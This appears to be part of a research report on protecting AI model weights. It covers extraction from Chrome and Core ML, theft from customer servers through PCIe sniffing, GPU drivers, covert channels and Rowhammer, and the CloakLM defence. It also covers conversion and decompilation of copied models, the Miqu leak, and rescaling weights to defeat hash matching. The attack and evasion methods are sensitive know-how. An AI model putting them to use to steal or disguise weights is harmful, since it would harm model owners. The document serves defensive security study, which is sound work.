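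These people made an ordinary copy of a file on their own disks, so they did not need the memory tools or app analysis described above.

Most Chrome users seem to have learned about the model only in May 2026, when some noticed the 4 GB file on their disks. Rumours spread that the file was a virus or spyware. Google told Android Authority that it had offered the model in Chrome since 2024 and used it for features such as detecting scams. It also said it was adding a setting to delete the file.

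Anyone who can copy the model can also copy each new version. Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that Chrome tests the computer's graphics performance before downloading a version with, for example, two or four billion weights. Each update is a complete new file, because the weights can change so much between versions that sending only the differences might be slow. For some tasks, such as proofreading, Chrome also downloads small sets of extra weights that adapt the main model, so Google's specialised adjustments are on users' disks too. Chrome deletes the model when disk space runs low, but it cannot delete copies that people have saved elsewhere.

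Google probably loses little from this, because Gemini Nano is much less capable than the models it keeps on its servers. A reporter who tried Gemini Nano as a chatbot for Gizmodo's *The Tiny AI Model That Lives Inside the Chrome Browser Hallucinates* got the right capital for Burkina Faso, but also a list of American presidents that included a "John F. Lincoln".

Websites can already use the model inside Chrome, and TrendAI found no limit on how often they can run it. Someone who copies the weights can also run them outside Chrome, fine-tune them or study them. A company that depended on selling a model of this size could not safely deliver it the same way.

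### Core ML encryption on Apple devices

Apple offers developers a more careful design than leaving the model unencrypted or hiding its key in the app. Core ML, Apple's framework for running models on iPhones, iPads and Macs, includes optional encryption. The developer uses Xcode, Apple's programming tool, to create a key for their team. Apple keeps the key on its servers, and Xcode encrypts the model with a copy while building the app. Customers receive the encrypted model without the key.

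The device has to be online the first time the app loads the model, because the operating system fetches the key from Apple. The operating system then stores the key securely on the device, so the app can load the model offline later. Core ML decrypts the model in memory each time the app loads it, and the file on disk stays encrypted.

A thief who unpacks the app or copies the device's storage therefore gets only encrypted weights, but the model is unencrypted in memory while in use. Nayan and colleagues compare Core ML with Samsung's Knox, which decrypts a model in the phone's memory, where it then works like any unencrypted model. Once the model is decrypted, an iPhone relies on its operating system to protect it. The system prevents apps from reading one another's memory and does not give the owner full administrative control. Owners who remove these restrictions by jailbreaking their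 phones may be able to inspect the memory. A Mac's owner has administrative control and can turn off some of the system's protections without a jailbreak.

Core ML's encryption also does not stop an attacker from running the model inside the app it ships with. The operating system supplies the key whenever the genuine app loads the model, even if a script is operating the app. Because the device needs a connection only for the first load, the developer has no obvious way to withdraw a model from a phone that has already loaded it.

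It is harder to say how often thieves copy models from iPhones, because most researchers have worked on Android. In *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, Hu (2023) attributes this focus to iPhone app files being difficult to obtain and analyse, and warns that the same weaknesses may exist on both systems, since many apps do similar things on each. DeMistify works only on Android. Android apps may have a worse record partly because researchers have tested them much more often.

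## Copying models from a customer's own servers

A server's administrator needs full control of the machine to do the job, whereas a phone's operating system restricts even the phone's owner. Suppose a bank licenses a language model with 70 billion weights, which take up 140 GB, and runs it on an ordinary server with several GPUs and no protected hardware. Each time the server starts, it copies the weights from the disk into main memory, then over a connection called PCIe into the GPUs' own memory, where they stay until the server shuts down. Different people can read the weights at each point.

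RAND (2024) lists 38 routes by which a thief could reach a model's weights, ranging from guessed passwords to a military takeover of the building. It names a customer's premises as one of five settings in which weights need protection. But the list is mainly for AI companies defending their own systems, so most of the routes are ways for someone without access to gain it. At a customer such as a bank, the administrator already has access, and technicians, contractors and cleaners can get close to the machine.

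### On the disk

The bank can set permissions so that only certain employees can open the weights file. RAND's catalogue of security controls also recommends separating the systems that handle weights from the rest of the network and guarding the room with badges and cameras. These measures stop an ordinary employee or another user of the same server, but not the administrator, who sets the permissions and can change them.

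Disk encryption protects the weights only against someone who takes the drive away, such as a technician replacing a failed one. While the server is running, the operating system decrypts the file for anyone with permission to read it. RAND warns that encryption alone does not stop someone with physical access to the machine, who can plant a device and wait. An $80 USB stick can type commands as if it were a keyboard, and a $180 cable with a hidden chip gives an attacker remote control. At Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, attackers posing as overnight janitors installed keyloggers, which record what people type, to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. A keylogger could also capture an administrator's password.

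The bank may also have copies of the file that it has forgotten about. Backup software copies whole disks, and engineers often keep a second copy on a test server with weaker security. RAND lists such copies, and drives that people throw away without wiping, among the ways thieves obtain data. The bank hardly needs a backup of the weights, since the vendor can send them again.

### In main memory

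Once the weights are in main memory, an administrator can read them with ordinary debugging tools, but the operating system stops other users from doing so. Many companies also divide a server into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. Whoever manages the software that divides the server can read the memory of every virtual machine on it.

A thief without a password can attack the memory chips directly. In a cold boot attack, the thief freezes the chips with liquid nitrogen so they hold their contents longer without power, then restarts the machine with software that saves what remains. RAND describes this as a way to steal encryption keys. A key may be only 32 bytes long, but a thief who also has a copy of the encrypted disk can use it to unlock all 140 GB.

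### On the PCIe link

On an ordinary server, the weights cross the PCIe link between the main processor and the GPU unencrypted. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone who records this traffic can rebuild a model from it. The attacker in the paper works for the customer and wants to avoid the yearly licence fee. The paper assumes that the vendor has protected both the main processor and the GPU well, so the attacker can read the weights only as they cross the link.

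The researchers placed a protocol analyser, an instrument for debugging hardware, between the server's main board and its GPU. They had already run known models and noted which small GPU programs each type of layer used. Then they made the target model classify one image and recorded the traffic. This produced millions of packets, many of them out of order, and only 1% to 2% were useful. Their software sorted the packets, discarded the useless ones, identified each layer from its GPU program and collected the weights.

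Researchers rebuilt three image-recognition models on each of three NVIDIA GPUs. Each rebuild took 5 to 17 minutes, and the copies were exactly as accurate as the originals on 10,000 test images. Earlier attacks of this kind had recovered only part of a model.

The largest of the three models had 15 million weights, and the bank's model has more than 4,600 times as many. The analyser could store 4 GB of traffic in each direction. A 500 MB model would have produced slightly more than that, because the packets carry a lot of additional data. At the same ratio, the bank's model would produce over 1.1 TB, which is more than the 64 GB that the larger analyser suggested by Zhu, Cheng and colleagues can store. They also suggest recording a model in parts, but a language model crosses the link only at start-up, so this would mean restarting the server many times. In 2026, Jain and colleagues wanted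 to test a defence against Hermes but did not have the recording hardware, so they imitated the attack in software, again on a small model.

The bank's administrator has no reason to use an analyser. It is more useful to someone who can enter the server room but can't log in, such as a maintenance technician. When a vendor runs its own machines in a customer's building, as AWS does, the customer's staff are in the same position. Locks, cameras and regular inspections of the server make it harder to install an analyser unnoticed. Encrypting the link would stop the attack, which GPUs that support confidential computing can do but the ones the researchers tested could not.

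### In GPU memory

The driver, a program that runs with the operating system's full privileges, controls the GPU's memory. An administrator can replace the driver with a modified one that copies the memory.

Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, built a driver like this as a research tool, because NVIDIA does not publish how its GPUs organise their memory. They added a function to NVIDIA's official driver that makes the GPU send any part of its memory across the PCIe link to main memory, where the driver saves it to a file. Jain and colleagues used this technique to copy 48 GB in about 45 seconds. The link has ample spare capacity for such copying during inference. Even while a model was loading, Jain and colleagues measured peak traffic of 6 GB per second on a link that can carry 32 GB per second.

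Jain and colleagues describe *TunneLs* as an attack in which another machine reads GPU memory over the idle link, without access to the server that runs the model, but the paper reports no such attack. Installing a modified driver requires administrator rights on the machine that contains the GPU. The bank's administrator has those rights, but an outsider doesn't.

The attack that Zhang and colleagues did carry out involves two customers who share a GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) splits one GPU into partitions, each with its own memory, so that a cloud company can rent them to different customers. The researchers found that the partitions still share a small cache of memory addresses. A program in one partition can send a 0 by filling one half of this cache and a 1 by filling the other half. A program in another partition receives the message by timing its own memory accesses.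 These normally take less than 850 clock cycles, but they take more than 1,250 when the sender has pushed the needed address out of the cache.

This channel carried up to 31,000 bits per second on a commercial cloud service. At that rate, 140 GB would take about 418 days to send, but a 256-bit decryption key would take less than a hundredth of a second. The sending program must already be able to read the weights, perhaps because someone has hidden it in the machine-learning software that the victim uses. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, describes a much faster hidden channel between two GPUs, which carried 4 MB per second, enough to send the bank's model in under ten hours.

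Researchers have continued to find leaks between customers who share a GPU. *PAGE404* (2026) describes channels between MIG partitions on a newer NVIDIA system. In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues attack the way MIG divides another cache. Jin, Guo and Zhang found leaks between virtual machines.

A neighbour who can corrupt the memory is more dangerous. Reading the same memory cells rapidly can flip bits in adjacent cells, an effect called Rowhammer. In July 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto used it on an NVIDIA GPU to make a model up to 80% less accurate, according to The Hacker News (2026). A later attack flips bits in the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data sits in physical memory. CyberInsider's *New GPUBreach attack achieves root access via memory corruption* reports that this lets one program read and change memory throughout the GPU, which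 would include any weights stored there. The attack works on GDDR6 memory, but the largest data-centre GPUs use a different type.

The bank can avoid all these neighbours by not sharing its GPUs. A 140 GB model fills most or all of the memory of several GPUs anyway, and Jain and colleagues note that large language models usually run on dedicated servers.

### Rebuilding a model from raw memory

A copy of GPU memory is a long run of numbers without file names or labels. Model weights are much easier to recognise in it than most programs' data, which would be hard to interpret because it is scattered and constantly changing.

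PyTorch and vLLM store weights in large continuous blocks to make them faster to read. Jain and colleagues found that 91% of the address space of a Llama model with 8 billion weights mapped to neighbouring pages of physical memory, compared with 96% for a Qwen model with 14 billion. A thief who knows the architecture also knows the size of each table of weights. At two bytes per weight, a table of 151,936 rows and 1,024 columns takes up about 311 MB, so the thief can look for a block of that size and read the rows in order.

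The weights stay the same for as long as the model runs, so a thief can copy them in pieces over several weeks, or make a second copy to correct errors in the first. Comparing two copies of the memory made an hour apart also helps to separate the weights from everything else, since users' texts and intermediate results will have changed. Because the model uses its layers in the same order for every token, someone who can watch the memory accesses can work out which block of memory belongs to which layer.

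Jain and colleagues tested how much this regularity helps a thief who has a memory copy, knows the architecture and has one example of a correct answer. Their software joined neighbouring pages into segments and tried the segments in different orders until the model produced the correct answer. It rebuilt models of up to 11 GB in about eight hours.

### CloakLM

In June 2026, Jain and colleagues published CloakLM, which is designed to remove these regularities. It adds about 300 lines of code to PyTorch and vLLM and needs no special hardware.

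CloakLM fills the spare capacity of the PCIe link with harmless traffic, which leaves less room for a thief's copying and makes the useful packets harder to pick out. It also loads the layers in random order, so their position no longer shows where they belong in the model, and scatters each table across physical memory in 2 MB pages. The model still works because the GPU's page tables record where the pages are, so the program that runs the model can read them in the usual order.

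With CloakLM running, the share of neighbouring pages fell below 3%, and the rebuilding software could not rebuild even a 64 MB model within the same time limit. In the imitation of Hermes, loading the layers in random order reduced the copied model's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, no better than guessing between its two possible answers. The added traffic increased the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

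The defence adds little delay. The added traffic lengthened start-up by 9 seconds for a model with 8 billion weights and by 36 seconds for one with 30 billion. Scattering the pages took between 1.5 and 3 seconds, and the model then answered as fast as before. An operator can scatter them again periodically to hinder a thief who watches for long periods, but doing it too often slows the model.

The test attack was fairly simple, since it only tried the segments in different orders. If the vendor had fine-tuned an open-weight model, a thief could probably compare each page with the public original. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so the closest match would show where the page belongs.

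A copy of the whole GPU memory may even contain the page tables, which hold the information needed to put the pages back in order. Zhang and colleagues found complete page tables in their copies and could extract them efficiently. They worked with older GPUs than Jain and colleagues did, but CloakLM also relies on page tables, and Jain and colleagues assume that the thief doesn't have them.

### When the customer controls the server

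Jain and colleagues aim to make rebuilding a model cost more than training an equivalent one, not to stop every thief. Their defence fails against someone who controls the operating system, as the bank's administrator does. They also don't claim to protect against anyone who controls the virtual-machine software or the firmware, or who can read the page tables.

The program that runs the model already accesses the scattered pages in order, so the administrator doesn't need to reorder them. The program also keeps a list of every table's name and dimensions, which it needs for inference. An administrator who reads the weights through the program therefore gets them complete and labelled. The administrator could also copy the weights from main memory before they reach the GPU, or run the model in a version of vLLM without CloakLM.

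CloakLM is more useful when the customer is honest and the thief is someone else, such as a technician with an analyser. It also suits machines that the vendor runs in the customer's building, where the customer's staff can reach the hardware but don't control the software.

To reduce the risk of theft by employees, RAND recommends that AI companies give very few people access to the weights, and only through software that lets them use the model without copying it. It also recommends requiring more than one person to approve particularly sensitive actions. A vendor can write similar rules into its contract with the bank. They might stop a single dishonest employee, like the one at a Mistral customer who leaked a model in 2024, but the vendor depends on the bank to enforce them. RAND's list also includes thefts that an organisation's own leaders approve. If the bank's managers want a copy,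 the rules may not stop them, because the people who should enforce the rules work for them.

### How long copying takes

RAND expects the most advanced models to take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent. How much their size helps depends on how the thief gets the data out.

| How the thief copies 140 GB | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Portable solid-state drive | 1 GB per second | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
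| Slow USB stick | 100 MB per second | 23 minutes |
| Office internet connection | 100 megabits per second | 3 hours 7 minutes |
| Restricted network link | 1 megabit per second | 13 days |
| Hidden channel between MIG partitions | 31 kilobits per second | 418 days |

In its own data centre, a provider can force a remote intruder to use a slow route, because the model's answers need little network capacity. A link limited to one megabit per second still carries about 31,000 tokens per second. The provider can watch for unusual traffic during the 13 days the theft would take, and it can ban portable drives from the building.

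RAND recommends hardware that enforces such a limit for companies that expect attacks by capable states. Some of the experts it interviewed thought a limit would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate users, while others thought it would be ineffective and cause those users serious problems. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a remote intruder could compress weights 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality, reducing the time needed to steal them from months to days.

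None of this stops the bank's administrator from copying the model onto a portable drive. The vendor could deliver a machine with its ports sealed, but the bank would have years to open it. The administrator could also copy the model slowly over the network, because the bank's own staff monitor the network and keep the logs.

Larger models aren't much harder to copy. A model ten times the size of the bank's would take up 1.4 TB, and copying it to the same portable drive would take 23 minutes.

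## Converting copied weights to run in other software

An administrator who has copied a model's weights still needs a program that can load them. vLLM loads Safetensors files directly, but llama.cpp reads GGUF files, many phone apps use Google's TFLite format, and weights copied from GPU memory are not in any file format. Conversion rewrites the weights in the format that the administrator's chosen program reads.

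Software pirates rarely convert a program to run on a different system. A Windows program consists of instructions for one kind of processor and calls to one operating system, so moving it to a phone would mean rewriting much of it. Pirates instead run the program as it is, in an emulator if necessary. But a model layer such as y = Wx + b is the same calculation on every machine, so a thief who has W and b can perform it in any runtime.

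### The steps of a conversion

A conversion program reads each tensor's name, dimensions and numbers, then works out which operation of a known architecture uses that tensor. The same tensor can have different names in different formats, so the converter contains a list of matching names. For example, one tensor in the first layer is called `model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight` in Hugging Face's files for Llama models and `blk.0.attn_q.weight` in GGUF files.

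The converter then puts the numbers in the order the new runtime expects. In the small layer worked through earlier, W has the rows (0.5, −1, 2) and (1, 0, −0.5). Some software stores the table transposed, with rows and columns exchanged, as (0.5, 1), (−1, 0) and (2, −0.5). A program that read those six numbers as two rows of three would get (0.5, 1, −1) and (0, 2, −0.5). For the input (4, 2, 1), its first output would be 3.5 instead of 2.5. In a whole language model, mistakes like this usually turn the answers into nonsense, so the thief notices them at once and can try another order.

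Finally, the converter changes the number format if necessary, for example from 16 bits per weight to 4, and writes a new file with the configuration and tokenizer.

A thief rarely has to write the conversion code for a published architecture. The llama.cpp project distributes converters for many architectures, because honest users also want to run their models in it. Gemini Nano had no official converter, but users still renamed, reshaped and dequantised its tensors. One wrote in *Oh man*, a discussion opened by BoscoTheDog, that OpenAI's o1-preview had cut the calculation time to about a minute.

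### What each format contains

File formats differ in how much they record besides the weights. Safetensors and GGUF files don't include the operations that use the tensors, so the runtime has to supply those operations.

ONNX, an open format for exchanging models between frameworks, also records the operations, as does TFLite. *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the contents of phone formats such as TFLite: the model's structure, its trained weights, its operations, the form of its inputs and outputs, and extras such as labels or a tokenizer. At run time, an interpreter goes through the operations and calls a ready-made piece of code for each.

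A compiled model has no such list and needs no interpreter, and its weights are often in a rearranged order.

| Format | What it contains | What a thief has to find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Names, dimensions and values of the tensors | The architecture, from a configuration file and published code |
| GGUF | The tensors, the architecture's name and dimensions, the tokenizer | Code for that architecture, which llama.cpp includes |
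| ONNX | The tensors and the full sequence of operations | Any processing before and after the model |
| TFLite | The tensors, often quantised, and the full sequence of operations | Equivalents for operations that other software lacks |
| Compiled program | Machine instructions and rearranged weights | The type, order and dimensions of every operation |

The amount of information in a file is a poor guide to how hard it is to convert. Safetensors files contain little, but most hold models with published architectures, so the missing information can be downloaded. A compiled program contains everything needed to run the model, but it is the hardest to convert because nothing in it is labeled.

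### Quantisation with four weights

Conversion often includes quantisation. For example, a converter might quantise the weights 0.12, −0.40, 0.33 and 0.05 to four bits each. Four bits can represent 16 values, and a simple scheme uses 15 of them for the whole numbers from −7 to 7. The converter divides the largest weight, ignoring its sign, by 7 to get the scale, 0.40 / 7 ≈ 0.0571. It then divides every weight by the scale and rounds the result. To recover the approximate weights, a program multiplies the whole numbers by the scale.

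| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2.1 | 2 | 0.1143 | −0.0057 |
| −0.40 | −7 | −7 | −0.4000 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 5.775 | 6 | 0.3429 | +0.0129 |
| 0.05 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.0571 | +0.0071 |

The rounding errors are permanent. Any weight between about 0.086 and 0.143 would also have become 2, so nobody who has only the 2 and the scale can tell that the original was 0.12. Expanding the file to 16 bits per weight makes it about four times as large without making it more accurate.

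The restored weights are still close enough to use. If all four inputs are 1, the original weights give 0.10 and the restored ones give about 0.114. In a layer that adds up thousands of weighted inputs, positive and negative errors partly cancel. Weight errors of this size would typically change an output by about 3% of its usual magnitude, which trained networks generally tolerate.

A single large weight can make the rounding of its neighbours less accurate. If the second weight were −4.0 instead of −0.40, the scale would be about 0.571, and the other three weights would become 0, 1 and 0. Practical formats therefore use a separate scale for each small group of weights, with 32 weights per group in one common GGUF format.

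TFLite often uses eight bits and adds a second number, the zero point, which Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*. The formula for restoring a weight is

weight = (stored number − zero point) × scale

With a zero point of 128 and a scale of 0.4 / 127, the weight 0.12 is stored as 166 and converts back to 0.1197. The error is about a twentieth of the four-bit error.

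A thief who wants to fine-tune a quantised copy usually expands it first, because training changes weights in very small steps. Suppose one step should lower the restored weight 0.1143 by 0.001. In the 4-bit file the nearest available value is still 2, so rounding erases the change. A 16-bit number can store 0.1133 almost exactly. The thief can instead leave the 4-bit weights alone and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to run alongside them.

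### The Miqu leak

The Mistral model that leaked in January 2024 went through all these conversions in public. On about 28 January, a user called Miqu Dev posted it on Hugging Face as miqu-1-70b, and an anonymous user of the forum 4chan linked to the files the same day. According to VentureBeat, the posting listed the same prompt format as Mistral's own models, and people guessed that "miqu" was short for "Mistral quantized". Some suspected that Mistral had staged the leak, since the company was known for releasing models without warning.

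Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of the customer. The Decoder reports that Mistral seemed to have no plans to remove the upload from Hugging Face. Mensch commented there that the poster "might consider attribution".

The leaked weights were stored in a llama.cpp file at about five bits each. That worked for running the model, but most tools for fine-tuning and merging were built for 16-bit weights in PyTorch's layout. 152334H, another Hugging Face user, expanded the weights to 16 bits and transposed the tables. Someone else had already tried this, and 152334H said the tables in the new version were rotated "less wrongly" than those in the earlier one.

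152334H gave both versions the same writing task, and their answers were identical for the first 22 words before diverging. Small differences in arithmetic can change one word, and every later word depends on the ones before it. The expanded copy also did well on standard tests, averaging 76.59 on Hugging Face's public leaderboard at the time.

Expanding the weights roughly tripled the model's size, from about 43 GB, plus scaling factors, to about 138 GB. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist quoted by VentureBeat, called the result a good "unquantized" version. But 152334H had only the 5-bit file, so the expanded model still lacked whatever precision Mistral had lost by quantising it.

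People built on the copy despite the loss. Hugging Face lists 25 fine-tuned versions of it, 13 adapters, 14 requantised versions and 50 merges, which combine its weights with those of other models. 152334H added a licence that forbids merging without permission, though 152334H had no permission from Mistral to distribute the model. Some of the 50 merges may be older than that licence or may have had 152334H's consent, but merging the weights is technically possible with or without permission.

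To make one of these merges, miquliz-120b, wolfram took 76 layers from 152334H's copy and 61 from another model with 70 billion weights, and stacked them in alternating groups of 15 or 16. This required no training and was possible because the tables in the two models had matching dimensions. Others helped to quantise the result again, into GGUF files of about three or four bits per weight and into a second format at several sizes. The model's page credits every model it derives from, including the "original (unreleased) model" from Mistral, and warns users that it comes from a leaked asset and has no licence.

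Mensch presented the leaked model as old and said Mistral had made good progress since. A vendor would have lost more if its current product had leaked in the same way.

### Making phone models trainable again

Phone runtimes such as TFLite can normally run models but not train them. They do not calculate gradients, which measure how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. A thief who wants to fine-tune a copied phone model has to move it to a framework such as PyTorch.

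Zhou, Gao and colleagues tested how often such conversion works, using 244 TFLite models they extracted after searching 173,905 Android apps from 2021 and 2022. They first chained existing tools to convert the models to ONNX and then to PyTorch, but only 16 worked afterwards. They then built REOM, which repairs the intermediate ONNX file, and converted 226 models, or 92.6%.

Most of the failures had mundane causes. When a TFLite file stores weights as 8-bit integers, the first tool adds an operation to the ONNX model that turns them back into fractions, but PyTorch's converter cannot handle weights produced by an operation. REOM calculates the fractions in advance, stores them as the weights and deletes the operation. If PyTorch lacks an operation, REOM can often build it from simpler ones. For example, it replaces TFLite's quantising step with a division, an addition and a limit on the size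 of the result.

Some models contain operations that developers wrote themselves or that newer software no longer supports. REOM tries to replace each of these with a supported operation that has a similar name. It runs 100 random inputs through both versions of the model and keeps the substitute if the outputs are close enough. This worked for 6 of the 24 models with such operations, and the other 18 were REOM's only failures.

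The converted models behave almost exactly like the originals. Zhou, Gao and colleagues compared nine image classifiers before and after conversion. Accuracy was identical for three and differed by at most 1.36 percentage points for the others. The researchers also used the converted copies to alter images so that the original models would misclassify them. One original model misclassified 89% of these images, compared with about 10% when the researchers used a similar public model instead and altered the images a hundred times as much.

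These apps are now four or five years old, and their developers mostly used standard parts. The high success rate applies to ordinary models whose developers did not try to prevent conversion.

### Decompiling compiled models

A compiled model takes more work to convert, because the thief has to identify its operations from machine code. In *DnD*, Wu, Kim and colleagues (2022) built a decompiler that does this. It analyses each stretch of code symbolically, with letters in place of numbers, to find the formula it calculates, then compares that formula with templates for known operations. For example, a loop that multiplies pairs of numbers and adds up the products matches a layer like y = Wx + b, whichever instructions the compiler used.

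An analysis like this can take too long to be practical in an ordinary program, where each pass through a loop may depend on earlier ones. In neural networks, the passes usually do the same thing to different numbers, so DnD has to analyse only one. It saves the recovered model as an ONNX file, which other software can read. Wu and colleagues tested DnD on three networks, two compilers and three types of processor. The recovered models, once recompiled, classified every sample as the originals had. They also recovered a model from a program for a commercial microcontroller.

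Liu and colleagues recovered the weights of VGG with a decompiler called BTD. It uses a machine-learning classifier to predict which operation each function in the program performs. BTD then runs the program on any valid input, even a meaningless picture, to trace which functions pass results to which others. Symbolic analysis supplies the dimensions and order of the weights. BTD took 60 hours in total to process the 65 test programs. Liu and colleagues also moved recovered models from Intel processors to GPUs, so compiling a model for one kind of machine does not prevent it from running on another.

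The guessing step was less reliable than it first appeared. Li and colleagues found that 57.9% of the training examples for one compiler, TVM, also appeared in BTD's test set. When they removed the overlap and retrained the classifier, its average accuracy ranged from 55% to 80%, depending on the compiler and its settings. BTD could still recover all the models exactly, but only after someone spent a lot of time correcting the wrong guesses.

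NeuroDeX, Li and colleagues' own decompiler, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to guess which operation a function performs from its decompiled code. GPT-4o also picks out details that would be slow to find by experiment. For example, if the number 0.020408 keeps appearing in the code, the function is probably averaging seven-by-seven blocks of values, since 1/49 is about 0.020408. NeuroDeX identified more than 97% of the operations correctly for both compilers in the study, without knowing the compiler's version. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

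Quantised programs are harder to decompile because the scales are hard to pick out from the other multiplications. NeuroDeX can read a layer's whole numbers but not always the scales they should be multiplied by. It therefore keeps the whole numbers fixed and trains only the missing scales to match the original program's answers. This takes far less data than training a new model. When a recovered model's first answer was wrong, the original's answer was often among its next few, and it was in the top five 86% of the time.

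All three decompilers work on programs for ordinary processors. Liu and colleagues explain that GPUs lack the tools needed to take programs apart and observe them. The models in these studies are also small. The largest, VGG, has 138 million weights, and the bank's language model has about 500 times as many. This difference in size may matter less than it seems to, because a language model repeats the same few operations in every layer, so a thief who understands one layer understands most of the others.

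A vendor could therefore slow a thief by delivering only a version compiled for the customer's GPUs. But these versions often work on only one type of GPU, so vendors may prefer to send ordinary weights and compile them on the customer's machine. In that case the administrator can copy the weights before compilation.

### What slows a conversion

Custom operations caused all of REOM's failures, so a vendor might add some on purpose. The vendor can give every operation in the model file a random name and ship a runtime that recognises only those names. Standard converters then stop at the first operation. In *DynaMO*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of disguise, including versions that hid the weights outside the model file and added useless operations. They could still use the names to find the function in the runtime that performed each operation, so they attached a small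 recording program to those functions and ran the model. They recovered 98.76% of the weights and identified nearly all the disguised operations.

Vendors and researchers continue to develop such schemes. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning as a Service* (2026) describes one that leaves only the model's layout in the file and moves the weights into a custom runtime. A thief then has to reverse engineer the runtime to get the weights, which takes much more work than reading an open file.

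Compilers also slow conversion as a side effect of fusing operations to save time. If a layer calculates Wx + b and the next operation doubles the result, the compiler can store 2W and 2b and drop the doubling. Someone who decompiles the program gets the doubled weights and cannot tell that there were two operations. The recovered model still gives the right answers, so the thief may never need to know. But fusion makes the code harder to recognise, and Li and colleagues had to add a separate procedure to NeuroDeX to handle it.

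Anyone could run Miqu because existing software supported its Llama 2 architecture. A model with a private architecture would have taken longer to convert, but new architectures mostly combine familiar operations. The ONNX standard defined 174 of these operations when Wu and colleagues wrote their paper, and a thief who finds the right combination can describe the new model in ONNX format.

Sometimes the model is easier to move than the program around it. A classifier may expect a picture of a certain size with brightness values between 0 and 1, while a camera delivers larger pictures with values between 0 and 255, so the app has to resize each picture and rescale its values. If a thief copies the model without this step, its first layer receives numbers up to 255 times too large and the answers are useless.

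The text recognition in Windows' Snipping Tool shows how much can depend on such code. One programmer worked out how to call Microsoft's recognition library from another Windows program, then tried and failed to run the model on Linux. The library did a lot of its own image processing, and it decrypted and loaded the model several times.

OneOCR Dev got further in *OneOCR*, decrypting Microsoft's file and converting all 34 models in it to run in standard software. Of these, 23 contained custom operations, but in 22 of them the operation was only a simple layer, y = Wx + b, with 21 inputs and 50 outputs.

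With every model working, the rebuilt system still matched Microsoft's results on only 10 of 19 test images. It mistook the edges of windows for text, missed small dots and read "job" as "iob". Microsoft's library contains ordinary code that resizes the picture to suit the text, joins fragments into lines and discards false detections. OneOCR Dev attributes about 80% of the differences to one such component. The project also ran Microsoft's entire library on Linux, using software that runs Windows programs, and the results were as good as on Windows.

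Vendors of language models get much less of this protection, because the processing before and after the model consists mainly of the tokenizer and the prompt format. A GGUF file normally includes the tokenizer, and Miqu Dev had posted the prompt format alongside the weights.

### Different numbers that compute the same function

A thief can also change almost every weight in a model without changing any of its answers. For example, suppose a neuron has an incoming weight of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 3, and between them applies ReLU, a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. For an input of 4, the neuron computes 0.5 × 4 = 2, ReLU leaves the 2 unchanged, and the output is 3 × 2 = 6.

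Multiplying the incoming weight by 4 and dividing the outgoing weight by 4 gives 2 and 0.75. The neuron computes 2 × 4 = 8, ReLU leaves 8 unchanged, and the output is again 0.75 × 8 = 6. For a negative input, ReLU produces zero in both versions. The factor has to be positive because a negative one would make positive numbers negative, and ReLU would set them to zero.

The same works for a whole layer, with a different factor for each neuron. If W₁ is the table before ReLU, W₂ the table after it, and D a table with the factors on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then

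W₂ · relu(W₁x) = (W₂D⁻¹) · relu(DW₁x)

Multiplying W₁ by D scales each of its rows, and multiplying W₂ by D⁻¹ cancels this by dividing the matching column by the same factor. If the layer also adds numbers b before ReLU, the thief scales those by D too. If the factors are powers of two, such as 2 and 4, even the rounding stays the same, because multiplying a floating-point number by a power of two changes only its exponent, unless the result is too large or small for the format.

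Llama models use a different step in place of ReLU, but they multiply its result by the output of a second table, whose rows a thief can scale in the same way. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 has 80 layers with 28,672 such rows each, so the thief can choose more than two million scaling factors. The thief can create further combinations by swapping neurons, as in the disguise described earlier. Zhou, Chen and colleagues use related changes as a defence, to disguise a model's weights while it runs.

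Converting weights also makes stolen copies harder for a vendor to find. The simplest way to recognise a file is by its hash, a short number calculated from the file's entire content. A site such as Hugging Face can compare the hashes of new uploads with those of known stolen files and block exact duplicates. But changing even one bit produces a completely different hash, so renaming a tensor is enough to avoid a match. Transposing, quantising, expanding, fine-tuning and rescaling the weights also change the hash, and most thieves would do at least one of these just to get the model running.

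The vendor can instead compare the weights themselves. This works well if somebody has only quantised and expanded the copy, since 0.1143 is still close to 0.12. Rescaling defeats a direct comparison, but certain combinations of weights stay the same. In the single neuron above, the product of the two weights is 1.5 before and after rescaling. Fine-tuning and merging alter even those combinations. Whether a watermark survives fine-tuning or merging depends on how the owner embedded it.

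A vendor can make such comparisons only with a file it has found and can open, whereas software can check uploads against a hash list automatically. For Miqu, a hash list would have caught only exact duplicates of the leaked file and missed 152334H's copy and the 102 models and adapters that Hugging Face lists as its descendants.

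## Digital rights management for media and how far it carries over

A film, like a weights file, is passive data, so it cannot check a licence, and any suitable player can show a decrypted copy. Film studios therefore cannot build hundreds of checks into the product as game publishers do. Instead, they encrypt their films and try to build players that use the key without revealing it to the player's owner. This problem is closer to protecting weights than anything in the software business, and the studios have been working on it since the 1990s.

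### How a protected film reaches the screen

When a subscriber starts a film in a streaming app on an Android phone, the service has already compressed the film, cut it into segments of a few seconds and encrypted them with a content key. The encrypted segments sit on ordinary web servers, because nobody can watch them without the key. A separate licence server supplies the key. *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit* (2022) describes this division as typical of such systems.

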